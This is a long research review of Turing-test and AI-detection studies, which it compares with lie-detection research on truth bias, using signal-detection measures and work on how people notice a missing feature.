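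Judges in these conversations did better when they had a person to compare with the machine. When a person talked to a machine, judges recognised 68 per cent of the people and 56 per cent of the machines (d' = 0.62). When people talked only to people and machines only to machines, judges recognised 64 per cent of the people and 43 per cent of the machines (d' = 0.18). The two situations differ in other ways too, since a machine may write differently when a person is replying. The machines, which included BlenderBot and GPT-3.5, are now of historical interest.

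Rathi and colleagues found that readers of transcripts did worse than the interrogators who had asked the questions. The readers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each correct in fewer than half of their verdicts. All three judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they judged people to be human, so their d' against that witness was below zero.

Judges who can't ask questions aren't always so easy to fool, however. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 397 people listen to recorded spoken conversations and say whether the second speaker was human. Their 2,968 judgements covered nine speech systems available in 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listeners accepted 87 per cent of the people speaking English and 70 per cent of those speaking Chinese, and they rejected the systems between 69 and 93 per cent of the time. In both languages, they rejected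 the weakest system more often than they recognised people.

These listeners heard recordings from which some clues had been removed. Li and colleagues discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, and they left out many human conversations with interruptions because most of the systems could not yet interrupt like people. Listeners recognised the systems mainly by their sound. The systems scored close to people for logical coherence and for remembering what had been said, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they seldom hesitated or took an audible breath. Synthetic voices reading scripts of real human conversations also passed less often than people, though more often than most of the systems. A machine whose words would pass in a text test may therefore fail a spoken one. These figures are for 2025 systems and may not hold for later ones.

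### Teammates who might be machines

In all these tests the judges knew from the start that they might be dealing with a machine. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* describes a test in which nobody told the 786 participants that some of their teammates were AI. They worked in groups of three on a survival exercise, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing, and only afterwards labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure".

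The published d' is 0.117, with a confidence interval that includes zero. When "not sure" answers are left out, participants recognised 495 of 740 people as human (67 per cent) and 217 of 575 AI teammates as AI (38 per cent). With human instead of AI as the positive status, these figures give a d' of 0.12 and a c of −0.37.

How far these participants leaned towards "human" depends largely on what one assumes about the undecided answers, about one in six of the total. If "not sure" counts as refusing to accept a teammate as human, the recognition rate is 56 per cent and the rejection rate 48, a gap of 8 points. If it counts as acceptance, as it effectively does in the published calculation, the rates are 72 and 32, a gap of 41 points. The d' remains close to 0.1 in either case.

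The study also calculates a d' for each participant and concludes that the average does not hide a few good judges. But participants gave only two verdicts each on average, far too few to show whether any of them was a good judge.

### The one-at-a-time results together

The table below lists the tests in which judges gave a separate verdict on each party. Human is the positive status throughout. The d' and c values were calculated for this report from the published rates or counts, and they assume bell curves of equal width. Since most of the rates pool many judges, the d' values probably understate what a typical judge can do.

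| Study | Pretender | Recognition (%) | Rejection (%) | d' (own calculation) | c (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?* | Various bots, 2023 | 73 | 60 | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 66 | 50 | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| | ELIZA | 66 | 78 | 1.18 | +0.18 |
| *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* | GPT-4 | 67 | 46 | 0.34 | −0.27 |
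| | GPT-3.5 | 67 | 50 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| | ELIZA | 67 | 78 | 1.21 | +0.17 |
| Its replication with students | GPT-4o | 71 | 23 | −0.19 | −0.65 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversation models | 66 | 47 | 0.34 | −0.24 |
| | Caption models | 67 | 46 | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| | Word-association models | 58 | 47 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* | AI teammates, "not sure" left out | 67 | 38 | 0.12 | −0.37 |
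| Li and colleagues, English | Nine speech systems | 87 | 69 to 93 | 1.6 to 2.6 | −0.32 to +0.17 |
| Li and colleagues, Chinese | Nine speech systems | 70 | 69 to 93 | 1.0 to 2.0 | −0.01 to +0.48 |

In the text tests, the recognition rate varies fairly little, from 58 to 73 per cent, while the rejection rate ranges from 23 to 78 per cent. Most of the variation in the gap between them therefore comes from the rejection rate. The gap in favour of recognition is widest among the students who met GPT-4o, the only judges in the table with a negative d'. If the gap came from a special skill at recognising people, one would expect it to be widest among judges who were good at telling people from machines.

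The rate at which judges recognise people may not stay steady, though. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* suggests that people are easy to recognise while machines imitate them poorly, and that judges will mistake more people for machines as they come to expect more of AI. The tests from 2023 to 2025 show no such decline in recognition, but they used different judges and formats and cover only a short period.

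### A person and a machine on one screen

A side-by-side test can't reveal a gap between the rates at which judges recognise people and machines, but it does measure their ability without the influence of a leaning towards either answer. In earlier side-by-side tests with older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025) obtained a very different result with newer models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a preprint that appeared in March 2025, a year before the journal version.

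The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness in 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some machines received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with information about the game and recent news. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The journal version adds a replication in which 205 online workers played 396 games lasting 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available.

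| Machine | Minutes | Judges chose the machine as the human (%) | Judges chose the person (%) | d' (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 73 | 27 | −0.87 |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 5 | 56 | 44 | −0.21 |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 5 | 38 | 62 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 36 | 64 | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 5 | 23 | 77 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 | 21 | 79 | 1.14 |
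| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 59 | 41 | −0.32 |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 15 | 56 | 44 | −0.21 |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17 | 83 | 1.35 |

ELIZA was tested in both formats, which allows a check on the theory. From the d' of 1.21 in the 2024 one-at-a-time test, the theory predicts that judges should pick the person in about 80 per cent of side-by-side games. They did so in 77 per cent of the short games and 83 per cent of the long ones. The two tests used different judges, but this agreement suggests that the side-by-side format did not make judges much better or worse at telling ELIZA from a person.

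Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human in 73 per cent of games. Judges who couldn't tell the machine from a person would be right about half the time, so these judges noticed a difference but misinterpreted it. Reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen concede that, in one sense, a machine that does significantly better than people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a successful machine need only seem more human than most of the people it competes with.

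The persona accounts for much of this success. Without it, GPT-4.5 lost to the real person in 64 per cent of games. GPT-4o's results also varied with its prompt across two experiments. Students judged it human more often than they did real people when it had the persona prompt in the one-at-a-time test, but it did no better than ELIZA with the short instruction in the side-by-side games. A rejection rate for "GPT-4o" means little without knowing which prompt the model was given.

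Longer conversations may have helped the judges a little. LLaMa's overall rate was 56 per cent in both experiments, but the shorter games included students, who were harder to fool than online workers. Among online workers alone, LLaMa's rate fell from 65 per cent in five-minute games to 56 in fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17. LLaMa's fall could be due to chance, and judges still took it for the human in more than half of the longer games. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but this can't be attributed to the extra time, because the model had changed too.

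More recent experiments have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finland in which 47 per cent of the judges' final verdicts were right, 44 per cent were wrong and the rest were undecided. Zhao and colleagues tested judges on written answers about short stories. The judges' d' for finding the human answer fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5, which is low but still better than chance. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group discussions with other people and several AI models correctly identified participants as human or machine 72 per cent of the time. The AI judges in the same discussions were less accurate and called too many participants human.

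It is less clear why judges prefer a machine to a person. Some judges who chose ELIZA said that it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. They seem to have compared each witness with their idea of an AI as well as with the other witness. Jones and Bergen suggest that a machine can beat real people by matching what judges expect of humans and differing from what they expect of AI. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

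## Why judges lean towards accepting what they are told

Psychologists were measuring people's tendency to say yes in lie-detection experiments long before anyone ran a large Turing test. In these experiments, some people tell the truth, others lie, and judges call each statement true or false. If honesty is the positive status, truth-tellers are the holders and liars are the pretenders. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished documents, the earliest from 1941, covering 24,483 judges who had no training or equipment. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds. Judges correctly classified 61.3 per cent of the truths and 47.6 per cent of the lies.

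The average d' was 0.24, so judges could barely tell lies from truths. The two rates give a c of about −0.17, a mild leaning towards belief. Players of *Human or Not?* had almost the same leaning (−0.18), although they were much better at telling people from bots than these judges were at telling truths from lies.

### Truth bias and the veracity effect

Truth bias is the tendency to take statements as true whether or not they are. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, judges answered "true" 57 per cent of the time, although most experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. Judges are therefore right about more of the truths than of the lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine, with Hee Sun Park and Steve McCornack, named this difference the "veracity effect" in 1999.

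*Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* explains that the veracity effect follows arithmetically from truth bias. Suppose a judge hears 100 truths and 100 lies and says "true" 114 times, or 57 per cent of the time. If 61 of those verdicts are about truths, the other 53 are about lies, so the judge correctly identifies 47 lies. If 80 are about truths, 34 are about lies, and the judge correctly identifies 66 lies. Either way, the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies is 14 points, because it depends only on how often the judge says "true", not on how well the judge recognises honesty.

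Here too, a yes deserves no more trust than a no. In experiments with equal numbers of truths and lies, Bond and DePaulo found that "lie" verdicts were right slightly more often than "true" verdicts (55.8 per cent compared with 54.1 per cent).

In experiments where judges caught more lies, they usually recognised fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in where judges set the cut-off between calling a statement true and calling it a lie. Some studies show no leaning either way. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, three raters made 3,468 judgements and were about equally accurate on truths and lies.

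### How the mix of cases changes apparent skill

Park and Levine used the veracity effect to predict how often judges will be right overall:

overall accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

The same formula works for people and machines. The table applies it to Bond and DePaulo's averages and to two groups from the Turing tests: the students who met GPT-4o (recognition rate 71 per cent, rejection rate 23 per cent) and the interrogators who met ELIZA in the 2024 experiment (67 per cent and 78 per cent).

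| Judges | Overall accuracy with 50% holders | With 80% holders | With 20% holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detection, average | 54.4 | 58.6 | 50.3 |
| Students, people and GPT-4o | 47.0 | 61.4 | 32.6 |
| Interrogators, people and ELIZA | 72.5 | 69.2 | 75.8 |

In each row, the judges' ability and cut-off stay the same. If four in five witnesses were human, the students would be right 61 per cent of the time even though their d' was below zero, but a judge who accepted everybody would be right 80 per cent of the time. For the interrogators who met ELIZA, accuracy falls as the share of human witnesses rises, because they rejected the machine more reliably than they recognised people.

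The formula assumes that judges keep the same two rates when the mix changes. This is plausible if nobody tells them about the change, and according to Levine, accuracy in lie-detection experiments does rise in a straight line with the share of truths. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 1,006 participants each judged 20 speeches without knowing whether 4 or 16 of them were fabricated. The mix had no significant effect on overall accuracy. If the formula holds, these judges must have been about equally accurate on real and fabricated speeches. Otherwise, they must have adjusted their cut-off as they went along.

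Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection, 343 judged truths and lies in equal numbers. The familiar accuracy figure of 54 per cent therefore applies to an even mix, which seldom occurs outside a laboratory. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the collection with this in mind.

### Default, reasonable guess or politeness

Levine's own explanation, set out in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), is that people are inclined to trust others and that this default serves them well. In this theory, belief is passive, while doubt takes effort and needs a trigger, such as a known motive to lie or an experimenter who asks whether a statement is true. This implies two kinds of acceptance. A judge who has to give a verdict may lean towards yes, while a person who has no reason to wonder accepts what they hear without judging it. Clare (2014),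 in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, notes that people in typical lie-detection experiments seldom think about honesty unless the experimenter prompts them.

*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) illustrates the second kind of acceptance with research assistants who pose as fellow participants. Real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at detecting the deception is close to zero instead of 54 per cent. A Turing test cannot show this effect because asking "human or machine?" itself triggers suspicion. People in ordinary online conversation are usually not asked that question.

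Street (2015), in *ALIED*, rejects the idea that people believe statements by default. On this account, people use whatever evidence a statement offers, and when that evidence is weak they rely on what they know about the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so belief is a sensible guess. Where people expect lies, they should lean towards disbelief, and Street cites research in which police officers do so. Street also objects that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers. If anything that leads someone to call a statement a lie can count as a trigger, it is hard to see what result would refute the theory.

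Street's account fits the rule for placing a cut-off, which gives expectations more weight when the evidence is weaker. But judges who followed that rule exactly would lean much further towards acceptance. With a d' of 0.24, a judge who expected 60 truths in every 100 statements and minded both errors equally should accept 96 per cent of the truths and 94 per cent of the lies. The average leaning of −0.17 would be right for someone who expected only 51 truths in 100. Perhaps judges expect many lies in a laboratory or overrate their ability. They may also move their cut-offs too little, as people often do.

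*Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* gives more direct evidence that people make poor use of what they know. It compared participants with a model of an accurate lie detector, which reached an average sensitivity (d') of 1.44. The participants did significantly worse, partly because they judged others by their own habits. Those who lied more were more suspicious of others.

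Bond and DePaulo offer a third explanation. People excuse their own lies as harmless but treat other people's as moral failings, so calling a statement a lie amounts to calling the speaker a liar. Judges should be more reluctant to make such a serious accusation against someone they have just talked to. Judges believed their own conversation partners 65 per cent of the time, while onlookers believed the speaker 56 per cent of the time. These figures come from different studies, but five experiments that compared the two groups directly found a difference in the same direction. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they told lies from truths.

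Politeness can't fully explain why judges in Turing tests lean towards accepting what they are told, because they usually give their verdict in private and a correct verdict of "machine" accuses only a program. Politeness is even less likely to explain why Zhang and colleagues' judges, who saw only a single word, leaned towards "human".

The speakers may also contribute to this tendency. Bond and DePaulo note that people who try to appear truthful generally succeed, so honest speakers and liars both seem more truthful. If judges do not raise their cut-off for calling a statement true, they will say "true" more often without having become more trusting. However, a strong motive to convince seems to backfire. Judges believed 53 per cent of statements from speakers with a special incentive to be believed, and 57 per cent of statements from other speakers.

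### What suspicion changes

In 1990, McCornack and Levine found that warning judges about possible deception reduced truth bias but did not remove it. Levine later summarised this research as showing that suspicion lowers accuracy on truths, raises accuracy on lies and leaves overall accuracy about the same. A shift in the judges' cut-off would produce this pattern. If judges with a d' of 0.24 moved their cut-off from its usual position to the midpoint, they would recognise 55 per cent of truths instead of 61 and catch 55 per cent of lies instead of 48.

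Not every experiment fits this summary. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reviews the research and finds that suspicion consistently reduces truth bias but has mixed effects on accuracy. In its own two experiments, distrustful judges rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, which would mean distrust had reduced sensitivity below zero. Levine doubts this because the behaviours that people wrongly associate with lying, such as looking away, have almost no relation to it. Relying on them should bring judges down to chance but not far below it, unless the few speakers in an experiment are unusual.

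Differences between people follow the same pattern as differences between instructions. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication in which more trusting people showed more truth bias but were no better or worse at detecting lies. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, police officers, judges, auditors and other professionals said "true" 52 per cent of the time, and everyone else 56 per cent. In the 19 studies where both groups judged the same statements, the professionals were no more accurate.

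In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2014) told raters that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the speakers would be truthful, and had them indicate their opinion moment by moment as each speaker talked. The stated share affected early opinions, but all three groups then moved towards belief. In their final verdicts, raters who expected mostly truths showed a truth bias, while those who expected mostly lies showed no lie bias. Each of the main theories explains half of this result. Street's account predicts the early effect of expectations, but something else drew people towards belief even when they had good reason to expect lies.

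Better evidence raises sensitivity. Street cites experiments in which judges came close to perfect accuracy when they had very informative clues, such as the motive behind a statement. Levine adds that outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies later, from a confession or from facts that contradict what someone said. Asking questions doesn't guarantee better evidence. In what Levine calls the probing effect, people find a speaker more believable after the speaker has been questioned, but they don't judge honesty more accurately. Questions help when liars and honest people would answer them differently.

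### Warnings and training against AI

Much of the research on teaching people to recognise AI-generated material uses images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) review earlier training studies in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* and find that many made people more suspicious of real images. In one study, accuracy on artificial faces rose by nearly 20 points while accuracy on real faces fell by 5. The gain probably came partly from better detection and partly from a greater readiness to say "fake".

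In their own experiment, 32 US government intelligence analysts took a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of AI-generated photographs, judging 40 images before it and 40 after. Their d' rose by 0.36. Their cut-off moved slightly towards "AI", but chance could explain that shift.

Kamali and colleagues attribute the improvement to real images, reporting a 14-point gain on them, but their design does not support this figure. Half of the analysts saw one set of images before the lesson and the other set after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. The 14 points are the difference between the changes in the two halves. Since both halves took the lesson, subtracting one change from the other cancels its effect and leaves mainly the difference in difficulty between the sets. Averaging the changes instead gives a gain of about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI images, which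 fits the changes in d' and cut-off.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five lessons in spotting deepfakes on 1,200 people in the United States. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfakes from real images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in the real ones.

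*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) provides the clearest evidence for text. Its 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, saw pairs of texts and said which one a person had written. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate. Because they were choosing between two texts, they could not have improved just by becoming readier to say "AI". Participants without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

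Simple warnings have had less consistent results. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* reports that telling people to expect artificial faces improved some of their classifications but not others. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants who learned that a video accusing someone was fake found it less reliable, but it still influenced their opinion of the person's guilt.

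A warning can also change how the people being judged behave. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some writers were warned about AI detection. Some of them then avoided the chatbot they were offered, while others relied on it more. In 2,000 paired comparisons, judges picked the warned writers' texts as the human ones more often than chance would explain, although automatic scores for AI use hardly differed. If an online platform announces that it checks for bots, the announcement may therefore change how its users come across as well as what judges expect.

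Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, varied the share of texts that judges were told to expect from AI, but the judges were language models reading German texts. When the stated share rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the odds that a text comes from AI rise from 1:4 to 4:1, and an ideal judge's odds would rise by the same factor of 16. The models' original versions changed their answers too little, while most of the versions further trained as assistants changed them too much.

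In a pilot study by Laubrock, four commercial models judged short German chat messages, and none recognised more than 16 per cent of the AI-written ones. Yet the confidence ratings of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave an area under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the instructions. Human participants reached 0.82 on the same messages. The model could therefore tell the messages apart at least to some extent, but its cut-off hid this ability because it led the model to call almost everything human. Politeness is not an obvious reason for a program to do this, although a model could have picked up a similar reluctance from human writing.

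### Is being a machine like telling a lie?

Judging honesty and judging humanity may not be as similar as these comparisons assume. A liar is an ordinary person who says something false for a minute or so, whereas a machine's replies could reveal that it is a machine at any point in the conversation. Most people also have a lifetime of experience with lies but only a few years with fluent machines.

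The objection is right about sensitivity. Bond and DePaulo estimate that, after allowing for chance, accuracy in lie-detection studies has a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy against machines depends far more on which machine is being judged. In the table above, it is 47 per cent for GPT-4o and 72.5 per cent for ELIZA at equal shares. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies of AI-generated content and concludes that people do not reliably beat chance on average, which resembles the result for lies but hides the differences between weak and strong generators. Recognising AI also does not seem to be a single skill. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people who were good at spotting artificial faces were not noticeably better than others at spotting artificial voices, although their confidence was similar in both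 tasks.

The leaning looks more alike in the two fields, at least in text. Zhang and colleagues' judges, who saw equal numbers of people and machines, called about 60 per cent of conversation partners human, while 57 per cent of verdicts in lie detection are "true". But people do not lean towards accepting in every test for AI. Before their lesson, Kamali and colleagues' analysts recognised about 64 per cent of real images and rejected about 78 per cent of AI ones, so they leaned towards answering "AI" (c = +0.20, with "real" as the positive status). Professional analysts in a study of fakes have good reason to expect fakes, so Street's account can explain their caution more easily than a fixed default can. By contrast, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* found that ordinary participants caught about 30 per cent of artificial faces, and super-recognisers,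 who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, caught 41 per cent.

Similar leanings could still have different causes, so a better test would ask the same people to judge both lies and machines and see whether those who believe the most liars also accept the most machines. The assistants who pose as fellow participants are a closer comparison than most lies, because they misrepresent who they are instead of a single fact. Truth-default theory predicts that people will hardly ever suspect a machine in that position. The experiment with undisclosed AI teammates can't test this, because participants labelled their teammates only when the experimenters asked, and the question itself was a trigger for suspicion. Their answers don't show how many had suspected anything while working.

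## Whether a mark is easier to notice than its absence

A leaning towards acceptance can produce a gap between recognition and rejection even when judges notice the signs of people and of machines equally well. But they may notice one kind of sign more easily. If human messages contain a mark that machine messages lack, a judge could accept a person because the mark is present, but could reject a machine only because it is absent. In several kinds of experiment, people and animals do better with a mark that is present than with one that is absent. If the same is true of conversation, judges may have a real advantage in confirming whichever status, human or machine, carries the mark.

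### Learning from a missing symbol

In 1969, Jenkins and Sainsbury reported that pigeons learn more easily from a mark that signals food than from one that signals no food, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature* (Looney and Griffin, 1978) describes the design. On every trial, the bird saw a lighted disc to peck. One group got food only when the disc had a black dot, and the other only when it had no dot. Both groups saw the same two displays, and the dot predicted the outcome perfectly for both, but the birds with the dot on the rewarded display did much better. In Sainsbury's thesis, *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning* (1969), those birds learned to tell the displays apart and the others did not.

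One explanation is that pigeons peck at whatever best predicts food. When the dot signals food, food follows it every time but follows the lighted disc on only half the trials, so the birds aim at the dot and peck less when it is absent. When the dot signals that no food is coming, the best predictor left is the disc, which appears on every trial, so the birds keep pecking on every trial.

Looney and Griffin's experiment shows that the effect can disappear. They used a green light in place of the disc and a tone in place of the dot, with five birds in each group. When the tone came just before the light, birds took an average of 4.8 daily sessions to learn that the tone meant food and 8.6 to learn that it meant no food. When the tone and the light came together, birds learned in 7.6 sessions that the tone meant no food, and they eventually did about as well as the fastest group. Of the five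 birds for which the simultaneous tone meant food, two hardly ever pecked. Pigeons can't avoid a tone by looking away, as they can with a dot, so a mark that means "no" may work well if the learner can't overlook it.

People show the effect too. Rassin (2023), in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, describes a 1980 experiment by Newman, Wolff and Hearst in which people saw cards with four symbols each. Participants guessed whether each card was "good" and then learned whether they were right. They needed an average of 17.8 cards to discover the rule when good cards had a triangle, and 62.9 when good cards had none.

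The difference was much smaller in Rassin's own test, in which 82 students looked at ten pages of symbols and tried to work out what predicted the appearance of a cat. The answer was the presence of a symbol on five pages and the absence of one on the other five. On average, students solved 2.9 of the presence pages and 2.5 of the absence pages. Forty per cent did better with present symbols, 20 per cent did better with missing ones, and the rest did equally well with both. They had no time limit and could compare all the examples on a page, which may have made missing symbols easier to spot than when cards appear one by one.

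Rassin also asked 78 students to imagine that an object was behind one of two doors and that they had a hunch it was behind the black one. They could open one door. Either door would show where the object was, but 63 per cent chose the black one, and these students also had a larger feature-positive effect on average. People may therefore prefer to look for what they expect to find, even when checking the alternative would tell them just as much.

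### Searching for a missing line

A related difference appears when people know what they are looking for. In *Search Asymmetry*, Treisman and Souther (1985) showed eight students cards with up to 12 circles and asked whether a target was among them. In one condition, the target was a circle with a short vertical line through its base among plain circles; in the other, it was a plain circle among circles with lines.

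Finding the circle with a line took only about 4 milliseconds longer for each extra circle on the card, so the students seemed to take in the whole card at once. Finding the plain circle took about 20 milliseconds longer for each extra circle, and concluding that there was no plain circle took about 39, as expected if people check the circles one at a time. On average they would find a target halfway through, but they would have to check every circle to rule one out. The students missed the plain circle on 14 per cent of the cards that had it among 11 others, while error rates in all other conditions were below 4 per cent. *Sequential search asymmetry* describes similar differences for pictures and sounds that come one after another, like the messages in a conversation.

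Phrasing the target as a negative did not make the search hard. People quickly found a green item among other colours, and also quickly found a "not green" item among green ones. An item that isn't green has some other colour, which stands out just as well. Treisman and Souther call such features substitutive, because removing one puts another in its place. Removing a line through a circle, however, puts nothing in its place.

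Much the same distinction applies to writing. Every message has some length and some degree of formality, so a text that isn't formal is informal, and a judge can look for either. Other marks, such as a spelling mistake or a needless repetition, can simply be absent. Whether the judge is looking for the party who has the mark or the one who lacks it should matter only for these other marks.

### What the judge would have noticed

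To conclude that something is absent, a person has to believe that they would have noticed it. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, gives the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing but wonders whether their nose is working, so they sniff a mandarin. Smelling the mandarin is evidence only that their nose works, but that makes it safer to conclude that the shop has no durians. Other negative conclusions rest on direct evidence, as when a clock showing half past two indicates that it isn't yet three.

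People can be wrong about their own perception. They immediately notice a reversed N among normal ones, but they check the letters one by one before saying that there isn't one, apparently because they don't realise that it would have stood out. Mazor also describes experiments by Strack and colleagues, who led some people to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones. These people became more likely to say that a common word had not been on a list they had studied, presumably because they thought they would have remembered it.

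A simple model shows what this means for a judge. It is a version of what Mazor calls the high-threshold model, in which a person either detects a signal or has to guess. Suppose that a share m of holders give a sign that no pretender can give, and that the judge always notices it and says yes. When there is no sign, the judge guesses yes in a share g of cases. Then

recognition rate = m + (1 − m) × g

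rejection rate = 1 − g

A judge who relies on a sign that only holders of a trait give can confirm the trait with certainty but has no direct evidence for ruling it out. The judge may still reject a larger share of pretenders than the share of holders they recognise. Suppose 40 per cent of holders give the sign. If the judge guesses yes for half of the parties who give no sign, they recognise 70 per cent of holders and reject 50 per cent of pretenders. If the judge never guesses yes, the rates are 40 and 100 per cent, and the judge appears to be very good at ruling out the trait even though their only real ability is to confirm it. Never guessing yes is the better policy when holders and pretenders are equally common and both errors are equally bad, because only 37.5 per cent of the parties who give no sign are holders.

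How much a judge can learn from a missing sign depends on m, the share of holders who give it. If 95 per cent of holders give the sign, someone who doesn't give it has only about a 5 per cent chance of being a holder. If 10 per cent give it, that chance is 47 per cent, so the judge learns almost nothing from its absence. If a stranger doesn't mention the town's annual flood, a resident trying to tell whether the stranger is local has to know how often real locals bring it up.

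People also seem to have less insight into their "absent" judgements. In *Stage 2 Registered Report*, Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021) had 105 people say whether a briefly shown, blurry picture contained stripes or only random noise, and then rate their confidence. People were slower and less confident when they answered "noise", and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. A randomly chosen correct "stripes" answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for "noise" answers. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no insight.

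This result does not extend to every kind of absence. Mazor and colleagues ran six more experiments, with predictions registered in advance, in which people distinguished pairs such as Q and O, or tilted and vertical lines. People were often more confident when they reported the letter or line with the extra feature. But none of the experiments reliably showed better insight into those answers once the researchers accounted for people's tendency to favor one answer. With C and O, insight was better for O, the opposite of the prediction. A C has open ends, which an O lacks, but it is also missing a piece. Mazor and colleagues suggest that confidence and insight are affected by different kinds of presence.

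Conversation tests may be more like discrimination tasks than detection tasks. Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, distinguish detecting whether something is there from discriminating between two things that might be. In detection, all the direct evidence is for presence, whereas in discrimination there can be direct evidence for either option. A machine's writing has properties of its own, and a judge who knows them has direct evidence that it is a machine.

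### Two questions with the same answer

Zhao and colleagues compared looking for a person with looking for a machine in a study of 3,824 people, each of whom made one choice. Participants read a short story involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, from a psychological test called Strange Stories. They then saw two answers to a question about what a character was thinking or doing, one from a person and one from an AI model. Half had to pick the human answer and half the AI answer. Afterwards they rated their confidence and explained their choice.

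The first experiment used 119 pairs with answers by GPT-4, and the second used 120 pairs with answers by GPT-5. Four people judged each pair in each order under each instruction, so neither harder pairs nor the order of the answers can explain any difference between the instructions. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, which removed accuracy as an obvious clue. GPT-4 had answered correctly 119 times out of 120, and people 295 times out of 400.

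GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers. In the table, the percentage after each d' is the share of correct choices that d' implies for a judge with no preference for the first or the second answer.

| Judges | AI answers by | d' when looking for the AI | d' when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (29%) |
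| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The percentages are rough because Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair from a handful of judgements and averaged the results. Their d' is for a choice between two answers, so it has to be divided by √2 to be comparable with the d' values in the earlier tables. This changes 0.27 to 0.19.

People did better when they looked for the AI than when they looked for the human. The difference was small with GPT-4 and larger with GPT-5, and neither is likely to be due to chance. Both groups had the same information and the same problem, so only the framing differed. If being human is treated as the trait, then the claim that judges do better when they look for whoever has the trait is false here. If anything, being an AI was easier to confirm.

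It is less certain that this is a difference in ability. A side-by-side test prevents judges from calling everyone human, but they may still be drawn to one of the two answers, whichever they are asked to find. In the GPT-5 experiment, people picked the AI's answer about 65 per cent of the time when looking for the AI and about 45 per cent when looking for the human. Judges with the same overall accuracy and no such attraction would have picked it 60 and 40 per cent of the time. A slight tendency to pick the AI's answer under either instruction would therefore produce the same figures as being better at finding the AI than the human.

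GPT-4 had a strong tendency to pick the longer answer, whether it was looking for the AI or the human. This was usually right when it looked for the AI, because GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, but it made GPT-4 wrong about 70 per cent of the time when it looked for the human. People did not make this mistake with GPT-4's answers, since they treated length as a sign of AI under both instructions, but they may have had a weaker tendency of the same kind.

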